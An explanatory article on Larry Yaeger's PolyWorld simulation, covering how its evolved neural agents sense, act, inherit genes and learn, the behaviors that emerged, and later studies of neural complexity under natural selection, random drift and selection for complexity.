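# PolyWorld: Larry Yaeger's evolving neural agents and the "indolent cannibals"

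## What PolyWorld was for and how its world works

PolyWorld is a computer simulation of a small ecology, written by Larry Yaeger at Apple Computer. Its agents, which Yaeger called "organisms", look for food, fight and mate on a flat plane, and a small neural network controls everything each of them does. The wiring of each network comes from genes rather than a human designer. Parents pass on their genes with random changes, and agents whose wiring serves them badly tend to die without offspring.

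The program belongs to artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, robots and other man-made systems. According to *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024), the field differs from biology in seeking the general properties of all life, not just the one instance on Earth. The field is still active. In *Microcosmos* (2026), Tensen, Regan and colleagues simulate creatures made of elastic filaments that swim in a viscous fluid.

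*Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) explains that evolution needs reproduction, heritable variation and competition for limited resources. Software can supply all three: a string of bits serves as the genome, the program copies it with occasional errors, and the world contains too little food for everyone. The programmer can either write a fitness function, a score that determines which individuals breed, or leave the score out and let individuals breed if they manage to. Many artificial life researchers prefer to leave it out, and Taylor quotes one of them, Thomas Ray, on why: "Such artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection." PolyWorld uses a fitness function to get started and then stops using it.

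An artificial neural network is a set of simple connected units, or neurons. Each neuron adds up the activations of the neurons that feed into it, weighted by the strength of each connection, and converts the total into its own activation, a value between 0 and 1. In PolyWorld, genes determine how the neurons are connected. The connection strengths change during an agent's life through Hebbian learning, a rule that adjusts each connection according to the joint activity of the two neurons it links.

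### Yaeger, Vivarium and the three aims

Yaeger came to artificial life from engineering and film. By his account in *An extended, very general bio*, he trained in aerospace engineering, computed the airflow over the space shuttle for Grumman Aerospace, and then directed software development at Digital Productions, which made the effects for *The Last Starfighter*. In 1987 he joined Apple's Vivarium Program, a research group under Alan Kay and Ann Marion. Kay (2004) recalled that Apple sponsored Vivarium from about 1986 to 1993. The program was largely educational. According to the profile *Pied Piper of the Computer*, Kay's team wanted children to draw their own animated world of plants and animals on a personal computer.

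Yaeger wrote in *Vivarium* that a simulated ecology had been the program's central idea from the start, and most of the group applied it to classrooms and user interfaces. Kay and Marion also supported Yaeger's studies of neural networks and artificial life, and he turned the idea into a research project on the evolution of behavior.

Yaeger presented PolyWorld at Artificial Life III, formally *The 3rd Interdisciplinary Workshop on the Synthesis and Simulation of Living Systems*, which the Santa Fe Institute hosted in Santa Fe, New Mexico, from June 15 to 19, 1992. PolyWorld won the meeting's "Best Digital World" award. Addison-Wesley published the paper in the proceedings in 1994. Yaeger later worked on handwriting recognition for Apple's Newton, and from 2004 to 2012 he was on the faculty of Indiana University, according to *Larry Yaeger's Home Page*. There he and two colleagues revived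 the program and released the new source code in December 2004, according to the project page, *Polyworld*.

In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994), Yaeger gave three motives for building the system. He wanted to find out whether complex survival strategies could emerge without anyone programming them. He wanted to make artificial life as close as possible to real life by combining as many of real life's critical components as he could in one system. He also wanted to begin exploring artificial life as a path toward artificial intelligence, using the same process that had produced natural intelligence, the evolution of nervous systems in an ecology.

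Yaeger compared the project to Stanley Miller and Harold Urey's "primordial soup" experiment, in which the chemists put simple ingredients in a flask and watched what formed. He started PolyWorld with much more complex ingredients, including nerve cells, a genetic code, a body and a way of reproducing. He left open how the nerve cells connect and what the agents then do.

### One time step

Time in PolyWorld advances in steps, and in each one every agent sees, computes, acts and pays for it.

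The program draws the scene from the agent's position as a color image of 22 by 22 pixels, then keeps a single row from just above the middle. One row is enough because the agents never leave the ground, and it saves computing time. The red, green and blue parts of the row go to separate groups of input neurons. The network has only two other inputs, the agent's current health energy and a random number. Food is green, but no rule connects green with eating. An agent that steers toward food does so because its network happens to turn that color into movement.

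The network then makes one pass from inputs to outputs and updates its connections. Every agent gets one pass per step, regardless of the size of its brain. Yaeger considered making bigger brains slower, as they are on the computer simulating them, but decided against it because neurons in nature work in parallel. Instead, he made each extra neuron use energy.

Seven output neurons control an agent's seven behaviors: moving, turning, focusing, lighting, eating, mating and fighting. The agent moves forward and turns in proportion to the activation of the corresponding neurons. Focusing widens or narrows its horizontal field of view, typically between 20 and 120 degrees. Lighting changes the brightness of a patch on the front of its body, which other agents can see, so in principle agents could signal to each other. Yaeger had not looked for such signals or found any.

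Eating, mating and fighting each have a threshold, and nothing happens until the neuron's activation exceeds it. They also depend on position.

- To eat, an agent must overlap a piece of food. The more active its eating neuron, the more energy it takes in.
- To mate, an agent must overlap another agent, and both must have their mating neurons above the threshold. The program then combines their genes, with some mutation, into a child.
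- To fight, an agent must overlap its victim, but only the attacker's fighting neuron has to be above the threshold. The damage is the product of that neuron's activation and the attacker's strength, size and current health energy, times a constant for the whole world. If both agents fight, the program works out the damage in each direction.

So an agent can refuse to mate but cannot refuse to be attacked. It can partly anticipate both behaviors from another agent's body color, because the activation of that agent's mating neuron sets the blue component and that of its fighting neuron sets the red. A gene fixes the green.

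Taylor argues that this list of behaviors also limits what can evolve in PolyWorld, because every interaction between agents has to come from this small fixed set. Yaeger accepted that there were limits of this kind. His agents could never evolve a sense of smell, for instance, unless a programmer added one. But he replied that natural organisms are also bound by the physics of their universe. That seems partly fair, though having only seven behaviors and one sense restricts evolution much more than physics does.

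### Energy

Every behavior costs energy, including eating. Write $a_b$ for the activation of the neuron for behavior $b$, $k_b$ for the price of that behavior, $N$ for the cost of running the brain, $D$ for a fixed drain and $s$ for the agent's strength. The cost of one step is then

$$E = s\left(\sum_{b} a_b k_b + N + D\right)$$

The neural term $N$ grows linearly with the number of neurons and the number of connections. Large agents also use more energy to move and turn, but they fight better and can store more energy. Because strength multiplies the whole bracket, a strong agent uses more energy even when standing still. Strength typically ranges from 0.5 to 2.0, so the strongest agents use four times as much energy as the weakest for the same behavior and the same brain, but they do more damage in a fight. Yaeger intended these tradeoffs to allow different survival strategies.

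Each agent has two stores of energy, health energy and food-value energy. Eating fills both, and behavior and neural activity drain both. Being attacked drains only health energy, and an agent dies when its health energy reaches zero. Its body then becomes a piece of food containing whatever food-value energy it had left, or a preset minimum.

Because an agent has two energy stores, a well-fed victim can die of its wounds and still be worth eating. With a single store, killing it would also destroy its food value. An agent that starves without being attacked should leave little food beyond the minimum, because hunger has emptied both stores together. A carcass is ordinary food, and any agent that overlaps it can eat it, not only the killer.

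Having children also uses energy. In the published version of PolyWorld, each parent gives a child a fraction of its remaining health energy, set by a gene, and the child starts life with the sum of the two contributions. In earlier versions the parents gave nothing and the child's energy was created from nothing, which matters a great deal for the "indolent cannibals". Under the published rule, a parent that gives more energy gives its child a better start but leaves itself closer to death. Two lines of agents could in principle be almost identical genetically and differ only in how much they give, though Yaeger had not yet built the tools to look for this.

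### Barriers, population limits and the start-up stage

The user sets the conditions of each PolyWorld run in a file that the program reads at the start. Food grows at random places, at a chosen rate and up to a chosen maximum. Impassable barriers can divide the plane partly or completely, which keeps populations apart and lets them diverge. The outer edges usually act as walls. They can also wrap around, so that an agent leaving on one side comes back on the other, or be open drops that kill any agent that crosses them.

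PolyWorld limits the number of agents to keep the computation manageable, and this limit can prevent a birth even when two agents meet all the conditions for mating. An optional rule can also prevent a birth, by making offspring less likely the more the parents differ genetically. Yaeger called this rule the "miscegenation function", a name he got from the biologist Richard Dawkins.

The program can also enforce a minimum population. The first agents have random genes and most do very badly, so many populations would otherwise die out before evolution could improve them. During this start-up stage, whenever deaths take the population below the minimum, the program creates a replacement. It may generate another random agent, breed one from two agents in a table of the fittest so far, or, rarely, bring back the best agent so far, unchanged.

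"Fittest" here refers to the start-up fitness function, a score that rewards eating, mating, living out the full life span, dying with energy in reserve, and moving. The program divides each reward by the maximum possible in its category, and the user can set the weight of each. Yaeger called the function "ad hoc". It is a guess about what a competent agent would do, and it is meant to keep the world going until competent agents exist.

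The stage ends when a population replaces its own dead through births, with no further agents created by the program. Yaeger's term for this is a Successful Behavior Strategy. From then on, he wrote, "there is no fitness function except survival", which has to include surviving long enough to mate. Some runs got there with their first random population and never needed the score. Others never got there at all, and Yaeger counted those as failures and left them out of his account of what evolved. (In a talk from 1993, Yaeger, in *PolyWorld*, has the program using the score "once" a stable strategy has emerged, where the paper has "until". The paper's order is the one that makes sense, and later descriptions agree with it.)

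Because of the population ceiling, survival was not quite the only test in some versions. Griffith and Yaeger (2011), in *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures*, set a ceiling of 300 agents and worried that it would stop capable parents from reproducing. So when a pair tried to mate in a full world, the program killed the agent with the lowest heuristic fitness score to make room. The score therefore still influenced which agents lived, long after the population could sustain itself. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, stopped using the score at either limit. In their version, every activity uses more energy as the population nears its ceiling and less as it nears its floor, and the score is only for the experimenter's information.

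### How much the hardware of 1994 could run

Yaeger's largest simulations held over 300 agents with up to about 200 neurons each. PolyWorld had to draw every agent's view at every step, so he needed the graphics hardware of a Silicon Graphics workstation. On that machine, the largest simulations took about 13 seconds per step. Worlds with around 100 agents took about 4 seconds per step, and small demonstrations ran at a few steps per second.

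Yaeger estimated that the largest simulations could get through 500 generations in about a week. At 13 seconds per step, a week holds about 46,500 steps. Agents had their first offspring at about 100 steps and lived for about 500 on average. A week therefore holds about 465 generations if each is counted from birth to first offspring, but only 93 if each is a full average life. Yaeger must have been counting from birth to first offspring. Since parents can have more offspring later, the true number of generations was probably lower.

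Later work gives some idea of how much lower the true number was. For runs of 30,000 steps, Yaeger and colleagues estimated 100 generations from the average life span and 1,200 from the minimum breeding age. When they traced actual lines of descent, they got about 400, or one generation every 75 steps, a quarter of an average life. If the same proportion held in the 1994 worlds, a week covered roughly 370 generations. The settings were different, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Yaeger's figure was only somewhat too high.

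Yaeger knew that these worlds were small. He imagined a million agents with a million neurons each, evolving for a million generations, and estimated that this would take about ten billion times as much computing power. He thought it might be enough to evolve the equivalent of "several new species of computational lab rats every week". Nobody has run PolyWorld at that size, but simulated ecologies have grown a great deal. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) reached populations of over 60,000 agents, each with its own evolved network, and ran their largest worlds for two million steps in about ten hours on a single graphics processor. At 13 seconds a step, Yaeger's workstation would have taken about ten months to run two million steps. The agents in the 2025 study live on a grid and do not learn during their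 lives, so the two running times are not directly comparable.

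## How genes build an agent's body and brain

An agent in PolyWorld begins as a string of bits. When two agents mate, the program copies a new string from theirs and uses it to work out the child's body and the layout of its brain.

### From bits to a body

Each gene is eight bits long, so it holds a whole number from 0 to 255. The program places that number on a straight line between a minimum and a maximum, which the user sets for each trait. If $g$ is the value of the size gene, then

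$$\text{size} = \text{minSize} + \frac{g}{255}\,(\text{maxSize} - \text{minSize})$$

Suppose sizes run from 1 to 2. An agent whose size gene is 00110011, or 51 in binary, is one-fifth of the way up the range, so its size is 1.2. Mut ​ation cannot make its descendants smaller than 1 or larger than 2.

Yaeger counts eight genes as physiology, though some of them have more to do with inheritance than with the body:

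- **Size** affects how much energy the agent can store, what it pays to move and turn, and how much damage it does in a fight.
- **Strength** multiplies both the damage it does and all the energy it uses.
- **Maximum speed** limits how fast it can go and raises the cost of moving.
- **ID** sets the green part of its body color and does nothing else.
- **Mutation rate** sets how often copying errors occur.
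- **Number of crossover points** sets how finely the program mixes the parents' genes.
- **Life span** sets the age at which it dies if nothing kills it sooner, typically a few hundred to a few thousand steps.
- **Energy to offspring** sets the fraction of its remaining energy that it gives to a child.

Large, strong agents win fights but use more energy than small, weak, slow ones. Strength uses extra energy all the time but helps only occasionally, so it should be worth having only where fights are common or decide who gets to eat. Size has an advantage over strength in one respect, because it raises the energy needed for moving and turning but not for everything else. A larger agent can also store more energy, which lets it eat more when food is available and keep more in reserve for offspring.

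Some of these traits are visible to other agents. The program draws fast agents long and thin and slow ones short and wide, so an agent with sharp enough vision could in principle judge another's top speed from its shape. The ID gene also makes mimicry possible, because a harmless line of agents could evolve the same green as a dangerous one, though Yaeger had not seen this happen.

### Crossover and mutation

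Agents carry one copy of each gene, not two as humans do. To make a child, the program copies bits from one parent at a time, switching to the other at each crossover point. There are typically two to eight points, and the program always places one among the physiology genes. Otherwise, most children would get their whole body from one parent, because the brain takes up thousands of genes and the body only eight.

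A crossover point can also fall inside a gene, according to Williams's 2019 dissertation, *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, which Yaeger helped supervise. If one parent's size gene is 00110011 (51) and the other's is 11001100 (204), a cut in the middle can give the child 00111100 (60), a value neither parent had.

Mutation flips single bits, and the effect depends on which bit it hits. Flipping the last bit of 00110011 changes 51 to 50, which hardly matters. Flipping the first bit changes 51 to 179, and the agent's size jumps from 1.2 to 1.7. Ordinary binary numbers also make some small changes hard to reach, because going from 127 to 128 means flipping all eight bits. PolyWorld can instead use Gray code, which writes numbers so that neighboring values differ by one bit.

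The mutation rate typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1, which is high if it applies to each bit independently, as Williams describes. A gene would then have a 92 percent chance of reaching the child without a mutation at the lowest rate, and only 43 percent at the highest. Since the rate is itself a gene, selection can act on it, which Yaeger called "a kind of meta-level genetics". A line tends to lose what made its ancestors successful if it mutates too much, and improves slowly if it mutates too little. Yaeger set the limits on the rate himself.

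The optional rule against unlike parents works on top of all this. In the later version of the program that Williams documents, the chance that a mating succeeds depends on the parents' genetic dissimilarity $d$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \operatorname{sgn}(b)\,|b|^{m}\right), \qquad b = \cos\left(\pi d^{\,k}\right)$$

The user chooses $k$ and $m$. With both set to 1, identical parents always succeed, parents with a dissimilarity of 0.25 succeed about 85 percent of the time, and parents at 0.5 succeed half the time. A larger $k$ makes the rule more lenient, and a larger $m$ widens the middle range in which the chance of success stays close to one-half. The rule usually takes effect only after a long run of births in which the program has not had to create any agents. Early populations can therefore mix freely, and lines that have already diverged are less likely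 to merge again.

### Describing a brain by its groups

In early versions of PolyWorld, any neuron could connect to any other, and the genome held a separate gene for the strength of every possible connection. A brain of 200 neurons needed 200 × 200 = 40,000 genes. Yaeger replaced this genome with a much shorter one that specifies groups of neurons and the general pattern of connections between them. He saw foraging and following only in agents with these newer networks.

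A brain has five input groups (red, green and blue vision, health energy and the random number), seven output groups of one neuron each, and typically one to five internal groups. Each internal group contains excitatory neurons, which make the neurons they connect to more active, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less active. Genes set the number of each kind, usually between 1 and 16. Every group except the inputs also has genes for its bias, a value added to each neuron's total input, and for how fast that bias changes with learning.

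For each pair of groups, the genome then gives three values:

- **Connection density** is the proportion of possible connections that actually exist. With a density of 0.25 between 8 neurons in one group and 12 in another, the program makes 24 of the 96 possible connections.
- **Topological distortion** is the amount of disorder in those connections. At 0, each neuron connects to a contiguous stretch of neurons in the other group, so what lies side by side in the agent's view can stay side by side in its brain. At 1, the program picks the connections at random.
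- **Learning rate** sets how quickly the connections change during life, typically from 0 to 0.2. A rate of 0 gives a fixed, instinctive pathway.

Each value comes in four versions, because connections from excitatory to excitatory neurons, excitatory to inhibitory, inhibitory to excitatory and inhibitory to inhibitory all have their own. That makes twelve genes for each pair of groups. For $N$ internal groups, Yaeger gives the total number of neural genes as

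$$12N^2 + 232N + 1026$$

For $N = 4$ this is 192 + 928 + 1,026 = 2,146. The list of genes accounts for every one of them:

| What the genes describe | Count for four internal groups |
|---|---|
| Connections among internal groups | 16 pairs × 12 = 192 |
| Connections between internal groups and the inputs and outputs | 76 pairs × 12 = 912 |
| Connections from inputs to outputs and among outputs | 84 pairs × 12 = 1,008 |
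| Neuron numbers, bias and bias learning rate of internal groups | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Bias and bias learning rate of outputs | 7 × 2 = 14 |
| Number of neurons for each color, and number of internal groups | 3 + 1 = 4 |

Those 2,146 genes can describe a brain of up to 185 neurons: 128 internal, 48 for vision, 2 for the other inputs and 7 outputs. A full connection matrix for 185 neurons would need 34,225 genes, about sixteen times as many. Nearly half of the 2,146 genes concern connections that bypass the internal groups, because each output neuron counts as its own group.

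The shorter description is less precise. A single gene governs all the connections of one type between two groups, so evolution can no longer adjust one of those connections without changing the others. Yaeger and Sporns point out in *Evolution of Neural Structure and Complexity in a Computational Ecology* that the program also fills in the details partly at random, so the same genome can produce a small family of different brains.

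Every genome has genes for the maximum number of groups, even if the agent uses fewer. If the maximum is five and an agent has three, the genes for the other two remain in the genome, unused. A mutation that adds a fourth group therefore doesn't change the existing three. If the program left out unused genes, the same mutation would shift the positions of other genes and disrupt the wiring of the whole brain. Unused genes also keep mutating without harming the agent, and they can preserve useful wiring until a later mutation reactivates it.

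### From an image to the input neurons

The brain's main input is a strip of pixels that the program cuts from each agent's view. The full image is 22 pixels square because that was about the smallest window the Silicon Graphics machine could draw efficiently. Evolution separately sets the number of neurons an agent has for red, green and blue, usually between 1 and 16 per color. For each color, the program blends the strip into one value per neuron. An agent with one green neuron can detect green somewhere ahead but not on which side. With 16, it can locate the green to within about 7.5 degrees at its widest view, 120 degrees, and to within about 1.25 degrees when it narrows its view to 20 degrees.

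Sharper vision needs more neurons, and each neuron uses energy, so an agent might do best with fine resolution in one color and coarse resolution in the others. Green is the obvious candidate, because food is green. In some later experiments, described in *How evolution guides complexity* (2009), Yaeger simplified the analysis by no longer making agents spend energy on neurons and connections.

Red and blue matter because other agents' bodies show their mating activity in blue and their fighting activity in red. The color changes smoothly with this activity, but mating and fighting start only when the activity passes a threshold, so an agent may begin to redden before it attacks. It cannot hide this, because the program sets the color directly from the neuron that controls the behavior. Only the green part of its color, which the ID gene fixes for life, could evolve into a disguise.

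### Activation and learning

At each step the program computes every neuron's new activation from the old ones. Let $a_j^t$ be the activation of neuron $j$ at time $t$, and $s_{ij}^t$ the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. Then

$$x_i = \theta_i + \sum_j s_{ij}^t\, a_j^t, \qquad a_i^{t+1} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha x_i}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the neuron's bias, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the neuron responds. The 1994 paper describes the bias in its text but omits it from the printed formula; Williams includes it in the formula. With $\alpha = 1$, a total input of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12.

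The program then updates the connections by the Hebbian rule, where $\eta$ is the learning rate for that type of connection between those two groups:

$$s_{ij}^{t+1} = s_{ij}^t + \eta\,(a_i^{t+1} - 0.5)(a_j^t - 0.5)$$

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the receiving neuron has an activation of 0.9 and the sending neuron 0.8. The connection changes by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.5), so it rises by 0.012. If the sending neuron's activation is 0.2 instead, the last factor becomes −0.3 and the connection falls by 0.012. The connection also rises when both activations are below 0.5, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

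The rule strengthens connections between neurons that were active or quiet together. It has no term for food, energy or survival, so eating does not reinforce whatever led the agent to the food. Whether the changes help the agent depends on how its genes have laid out the network. A stronger connection makes two neurons more likely to be active together, which strengthens it further, so PolyWorld caps the strength of connections and can make them decay. In the version Williams describes, decay applies only to connections above half the maximum strength, and it grows as they approach the maximum.

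### Before birth

Because the genes no longer store the strength of each connection, the program first assigns a new brain's strengths at random. It then feeds the brain images of random noise, with learning switched on, before the agent enters the world. Yaeger took the idea from Ralph Linsker, whose simulated visual cortex received only noise and still developed cells that responded to spots of light or to lines at a particular angle. The network's layout and learning rule produced these cells in Linsker's model, and Yaeger hoped that layout and learning would have a similar effect in PolyWorld. He had not yet analyzed his agents' brains to find out.

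Agents keep learning after birth but do not pass on what they learn, so evolution in PolyWorld is Darwinian, not Lamarckian. A child inherits its parents' genes for density, distortion and learning rate, then starts again from random connection strengths and noise. Selection can still favor layouts that tend to learn something useful.

It is unclear how much this learning matters to the agents. In ten runs by Yaeger and Sporns, the average value of the learning-rate genes rose almost steadily for 10,000 steps, which suggests that faster learners did better. But Yaeger later acknowledged that the study had no control runs to separate natural selection from random drift. In some experiments, Williams confined learning to a much longer period before birth and then froze every connection for life. Those populations still evolved ways to survive, so learning after birth was not necessary in his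 worlds.

### What is built in and what evolves

Evolution in PolyWorld sets the traits of the body, the number of neurons, the pattern of connections and the rates of learning, mutation and crossover. The programmer supplies the seven behaviors, the neurons that trigger them, the senses, the learning rule and the genetic code. Yaeger suggested letting the genes choose among several learning rules, and even letting the genetic code evolve, but he had done neither. He also argued that every artificial life system has to assume something, citing the remark by Chris Langton, the founder of the field, that each must write an "I.O.U." at some level of detail.

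Later experiments also built in some of the starting behavior. The first agents in the 1994 worlds had random genes, though Yaeger could bias them toward having more bits off than on because he expected sparser genomes to work better. In the later runs, Yaeger and Sporns gave every first agent the same hand-designed genome, which made it move toward green, turn away from red and attack it, and mate with blue. Evolution had to improve that genome before it could sustain a population, but the agents' movement toward food did not evolve from scratch. Similar runs from random genes also produced viable populations, but the time they took varied so widely that the runs were hard to compare.

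## What evolved, and what later experiments measured

Yaeger learned what had evolved mostly by watching his agents. He called a group of agents that shared a distinctive behavior a "species." He assumed that genetic differences caused the differences in behavior. That is reasonable when genes specify both body and brain, but he had no tools for comparing thousands of genes and did not check.

### Joggers, edge runners and dervishes

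The "frenetic joggers" were the first population to succeed. They ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate. Their world had plenty of food, no barriers, and edges that wrapped around, so an agent running in a straight line met food and other joggers often enough to live and reproduce. Yaeger added that nothing in this world kept different lineages apart. Whatever diversity the early population had soon blended into a single species, which dominated for the rest of the run.

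The "edge runners" lived in worlds with walls and ran continually around the edge. A wall guides an agent that steers badly. Once enough agents follow the same wall, those that die along the way leave food for the others, and mates are easy to find. A runner can meet one just by going a little faster or slower, turning around, or stopping to wait. In *Polyworld Movies*, a page of annotated recordings, Yaeger describes later agents that ran for most of their lives, then stopped near the end and had three or four offspring with passing runners. Edge runners bred so fast that they filled the world to its population ceiling and left other agents no room to reproduce, so their dominance was partly due to that limit.

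The "dervishes" evolved in a world with open edges, where agents that ran straight ahead fell to their deaths. They turned rapidly in circles, which kept them away from the edges but still let them reach food and mates. This behavior lasted for many hundreds of generations, while the amount of fighting kept changing. Yaeger could see the changes because fighting turns an agent's body red. Whole groups tended to fight or hold back together, and waves of color passed through them as agents from neighboring groups mixed in.

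He compared this to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating with those who cooperate and retaliating against those who don't. The comparison is only suggestive, because color shows how much the agents fought but not whether each was responding to what its neighbors had just done.

It is also unclear how often dervishes evolved. The 1994 paper lists them among the species that appeared in several simulations, but in his notes on the recordings, Yaeger describes the dervishes' world as his first and only one with open edges. He may have run that world more than once.

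These and the indolent cannibals, which hardly moved, were the simple species, and all of them could have lived without sight. Yaeger had built PolyWorld assuming that vision would be so useful that agents would evolve to rely on it, yet these agents succeeded by doing the same thing whatever was in front of them. He thought they could still serve as a kind of null hypothesis about real animals. When animals gather in corners or follow walls, obstacles and poor steering may be enough to explain it.

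### Behavior that responded to the world

In other runs the agents varied too much to sort into species, and these produced the more complex behavior. Yaeger listed six kinds:

| Behavior | Where Yaeger saw it |
|---|---|
| Speeding up at the sight of something | Several runs; the first visual response to evolve |
| Running away when attacked | Several runs |
| Fighting back when attacked | Several runs |
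| Grazing: slowing down at each patch of food | Several runs, but only a few instances, and none in early runs |
| Foraging: seeking out food and circling it | One run |
| Following other agents | The same run |

Only some of these behaviors clearly need sight. An attack lowers an agent's health energy, which is one of the inputs to its brain, so an agent could flee or fight back without sight. Grazing could also work without sight, since Yaeger explained it as an agent noticing that its energy is rising and staying put until the rise stops. Foraging, following and speeding up in response to an image are better evidence that the agents had evolved to use vision.

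The foragers circled food while they ate it. Followers formed small swarms, and in one case a few agents seemed to chase each other. A swarm keeps mates close by, and because it drifts, it also reaches new food as the old runs out. Yaeger thought an attraction to bright or moving objects would be enough to produce a swarm. Tens or hundreds of agents foraged and followed, but all in a single run, the latest when Yaeger was writing.

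The evidence for all of this is observation and video. Yaeger did not count how often each behavior occurred under controlled conditions, and he had not analyzed the brains that produced it. He was also changing the program almost continuously. He thought the newer network design had probably made foraging and following possible, but he had no runs that differed only in network type, so he could not separate its effect from those of his other changes. He published the source code and settings so that others could repeat the later results.

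Flocking, at least, evolved again. Williams saw it in 2019 in worlds where agents had to search for food, and the flocks became tighter when he added poison. In his version, an agent's body is greener the more food energy it holds, so an agent that steers toward green also steers toward well-fed neighbors. This may be part of the reason the agents flocked.

### A measure of neural complexity

When Yaeger revived PolyWorld at Indiana University in 2004, he wanted to measure what he had previously only watched. He and the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns chose neural complexity, which is high when the parts of a network are both specialized and coordinated. Sporns had developed the measure with Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman. The PolyWorld studies use a simplified form:

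$$C(X) = H(X) - \sum_i H(x_i \mid X - x_i)$$

Here $X$ is the set of neurons and $H$ is entropy, which measures how unpredictable their activity is. The first term is the entropy of the whole network. Each term in the sum is the uncertainty that remains about one neuron's activity, given the activity of all the others.

If four neurons are each on half the time and switch independently, the network has 4 bits of entropy, and the states of the other three don't help predict any one neuron, so $C = 4 - 4 = 0$. If all four always match, the network has 1 bit of entropy, and each neuron's state can be worked out from the others, so $C = 1 - 0 = 1$. If they form two independent pairs of matching neurons, $C = 2 - 0 = 2$. The pairs score highest because they combine differences between neurons with links between them. According to Williams, the published values are $C$ divided by the number of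 neurons, which would make these scores 0, 0.25 and 0.5.

In ten runs of 10,000 steps, Yaeger and Sporns found a modest but statistically significant rise in complexity. The number of neurons stayed about the same while the connections between them became denser and stronger. But the first agents had very simple brains, so random changes to their genes would tend to make the brains more complex even if complexity did not help the agents survive. The biologist John Maynard Smith had called this the "obvious and uninteresting explanation" for the growth of complexity in the history of life, and these runs could not rule it out.

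### Running evolution without selection

Yaeger and colleagues tested that explanation with a new kind of control, first presented in 2008. They recorded the time of every birth and death in a normal run. Then they started a second run, the lockstep run, from the same conditions, but agents in it could not breed or die through their own behavior. Instead, the program bred two randomly chosen agents at the time of each recorded birth and killed a randomly chosen agent at the time of each recorded death. The two runs had the same population size at every step and about the same amount of mutation and crossover, but only in the normal run did behavior affect which genes survived.

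They ran ten such pairs for 30,000 steps each, or about 400 generations. Most of the food grew in a large patch at one end of the world and the rest in a small patch at the other. Two barriers divided most of the space into thirds.

For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose significantly faster in the normal runs than in the lockstep runs. It then leveled off in the normal runs but kept rising in the lockstep runs, where it overtook the normal runs at about step 7,000 and stayed significantly higher from about step 8,000 to the end. Average complexity reached about 0.275 in the normal runs and 0.33 in the lockstep runs.

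The researchers concluded that natural selection favored more complex brains only until the agents had a way of life that was "good enough". After that, most changes were likely to do harm, so selection held complexity roughly steady. Complexity also leveled off in the lockstep runs, where selection did not restrain it, but only because random mutation had left about half the bits in each genome on and half off, and further changes just shuffled them.

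In three of the ten normal runs, complexity rose again after step 20,000, to about the level of the lockstep runs. The researchers inferred that a better strategy had appeared and spread, which is plausible, but they did not identify it. Since the other seven runs stayed fairly flat, 400 generations may have been too few to show whether a second rise is common.

Williams later ran ten new pairs for 15,000 steps and measured complexity differently. He took each agent's brain out of the world after the run and fed it random noise, so that what the agent had happened to see could not affect the result. He found the same early advantage for the normal runs. He also measured selection on the genes directly, by comparing the diversity $d_i$ of each gene in the two kinds of run:

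$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i^{\text{normal}}}{d_i^{\text{lockstep}}} - 1$$

$S$ was positive for the first few thousand steps, meaning that the genes in the normal run were diversifying faster than they would by chance, and then turned negative as selection kept them stable. This fits the explanation Yaeger's group had proposed.

Selection constrained the gene for strength more tightly than any other, including the genes for the brain. It fell toward low values and stayed there. Dead agents left no food in this world, so winning fights brought little to offset the energy that strength uses.

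### Breeding for complexity

Yaeger and Sporns also wondered whether rewarding complexity directly would speed up its evolution. In a few runs, they replaced natural selection with selection for neural complexity. The program calculated each agent's complexity when it died and kept a list of the agents with the highest scores so far, typically 30. It replaced each dead agent with the offspring of two agents from the list. Finding food and mates no longer had any direct effect on whether an agent's genes survived.

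Complexity rose to about 0.9, roughly three times its level under natural selection, but the agents were no better at living in PolyWorld. Yaeger described one of these runs in detail in 2009. From about step 6,000, when complexity had reached about 0.75, most agents spun in small loops and ignored both food and each other. Near the peak, their behavior became more varied, though some still spun. The agents still did not look for food and showed little sign of the interaction that mating would require.

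Yaeger's explanation is that spinning gives the brain the kind of input that produces a high score. As an agent turns, its view keeps changing, but neighboring pixels and successive images still resemble each other. The input is therefore both varied and correlated, and both properties carry through to the rest of the network.

Rewarding complexity can also produce useful behavior. Sporns and Max Lungarella had earlier evolved a robotic arm by selecting for complexity, and it became as good at grasping a moving block as an arm selected for grasping. Yaeger pointed out that the block was the arm's only source of structured input, so the arm could raise its complexity only by attending to the block. A PolyWorld agent had many sources of structured input and could get enough by turning on the spot.

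There were few runs, and at least one was in a difficult world. In the run Yaeger put on video, the food patches moved and barriers slowly grew between them. He noted that natural selection had not done well there either. The agents' neglect of food in that run is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a world where naturally evolved agents had learned to find it.

### Complexity and adaptation

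Yaeger's 2009 paper also compared complexity with how well the agents used their food. In what ecologists call an ideal free distribution, animals spread over patches of food in proportion to the amount in each, so none would gain by moving. With 80 percent of the food in one patch and 20 percent in the other, the agents should split 80/20 as well. In the normal runs they mostly did so by about step 4,000, and little changed after step 7,000. Selection raised complexity during the same period. Agents in the lockstep runs never divided this way, even after their brains had become more complex than those in the normal runs.

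So complexity accompanied adaptation when it arose through natural selection, but not when it came from random drift or a score. This does not show that greater complexity caused the better foraging, because many things changed in the same few thousand steps. Williams's comparison of three increasingly difficult worlds is more direct evidence. He fixed the genes for the body so that only the brain could adapt, and found that complexity was higher in the harder worlds.

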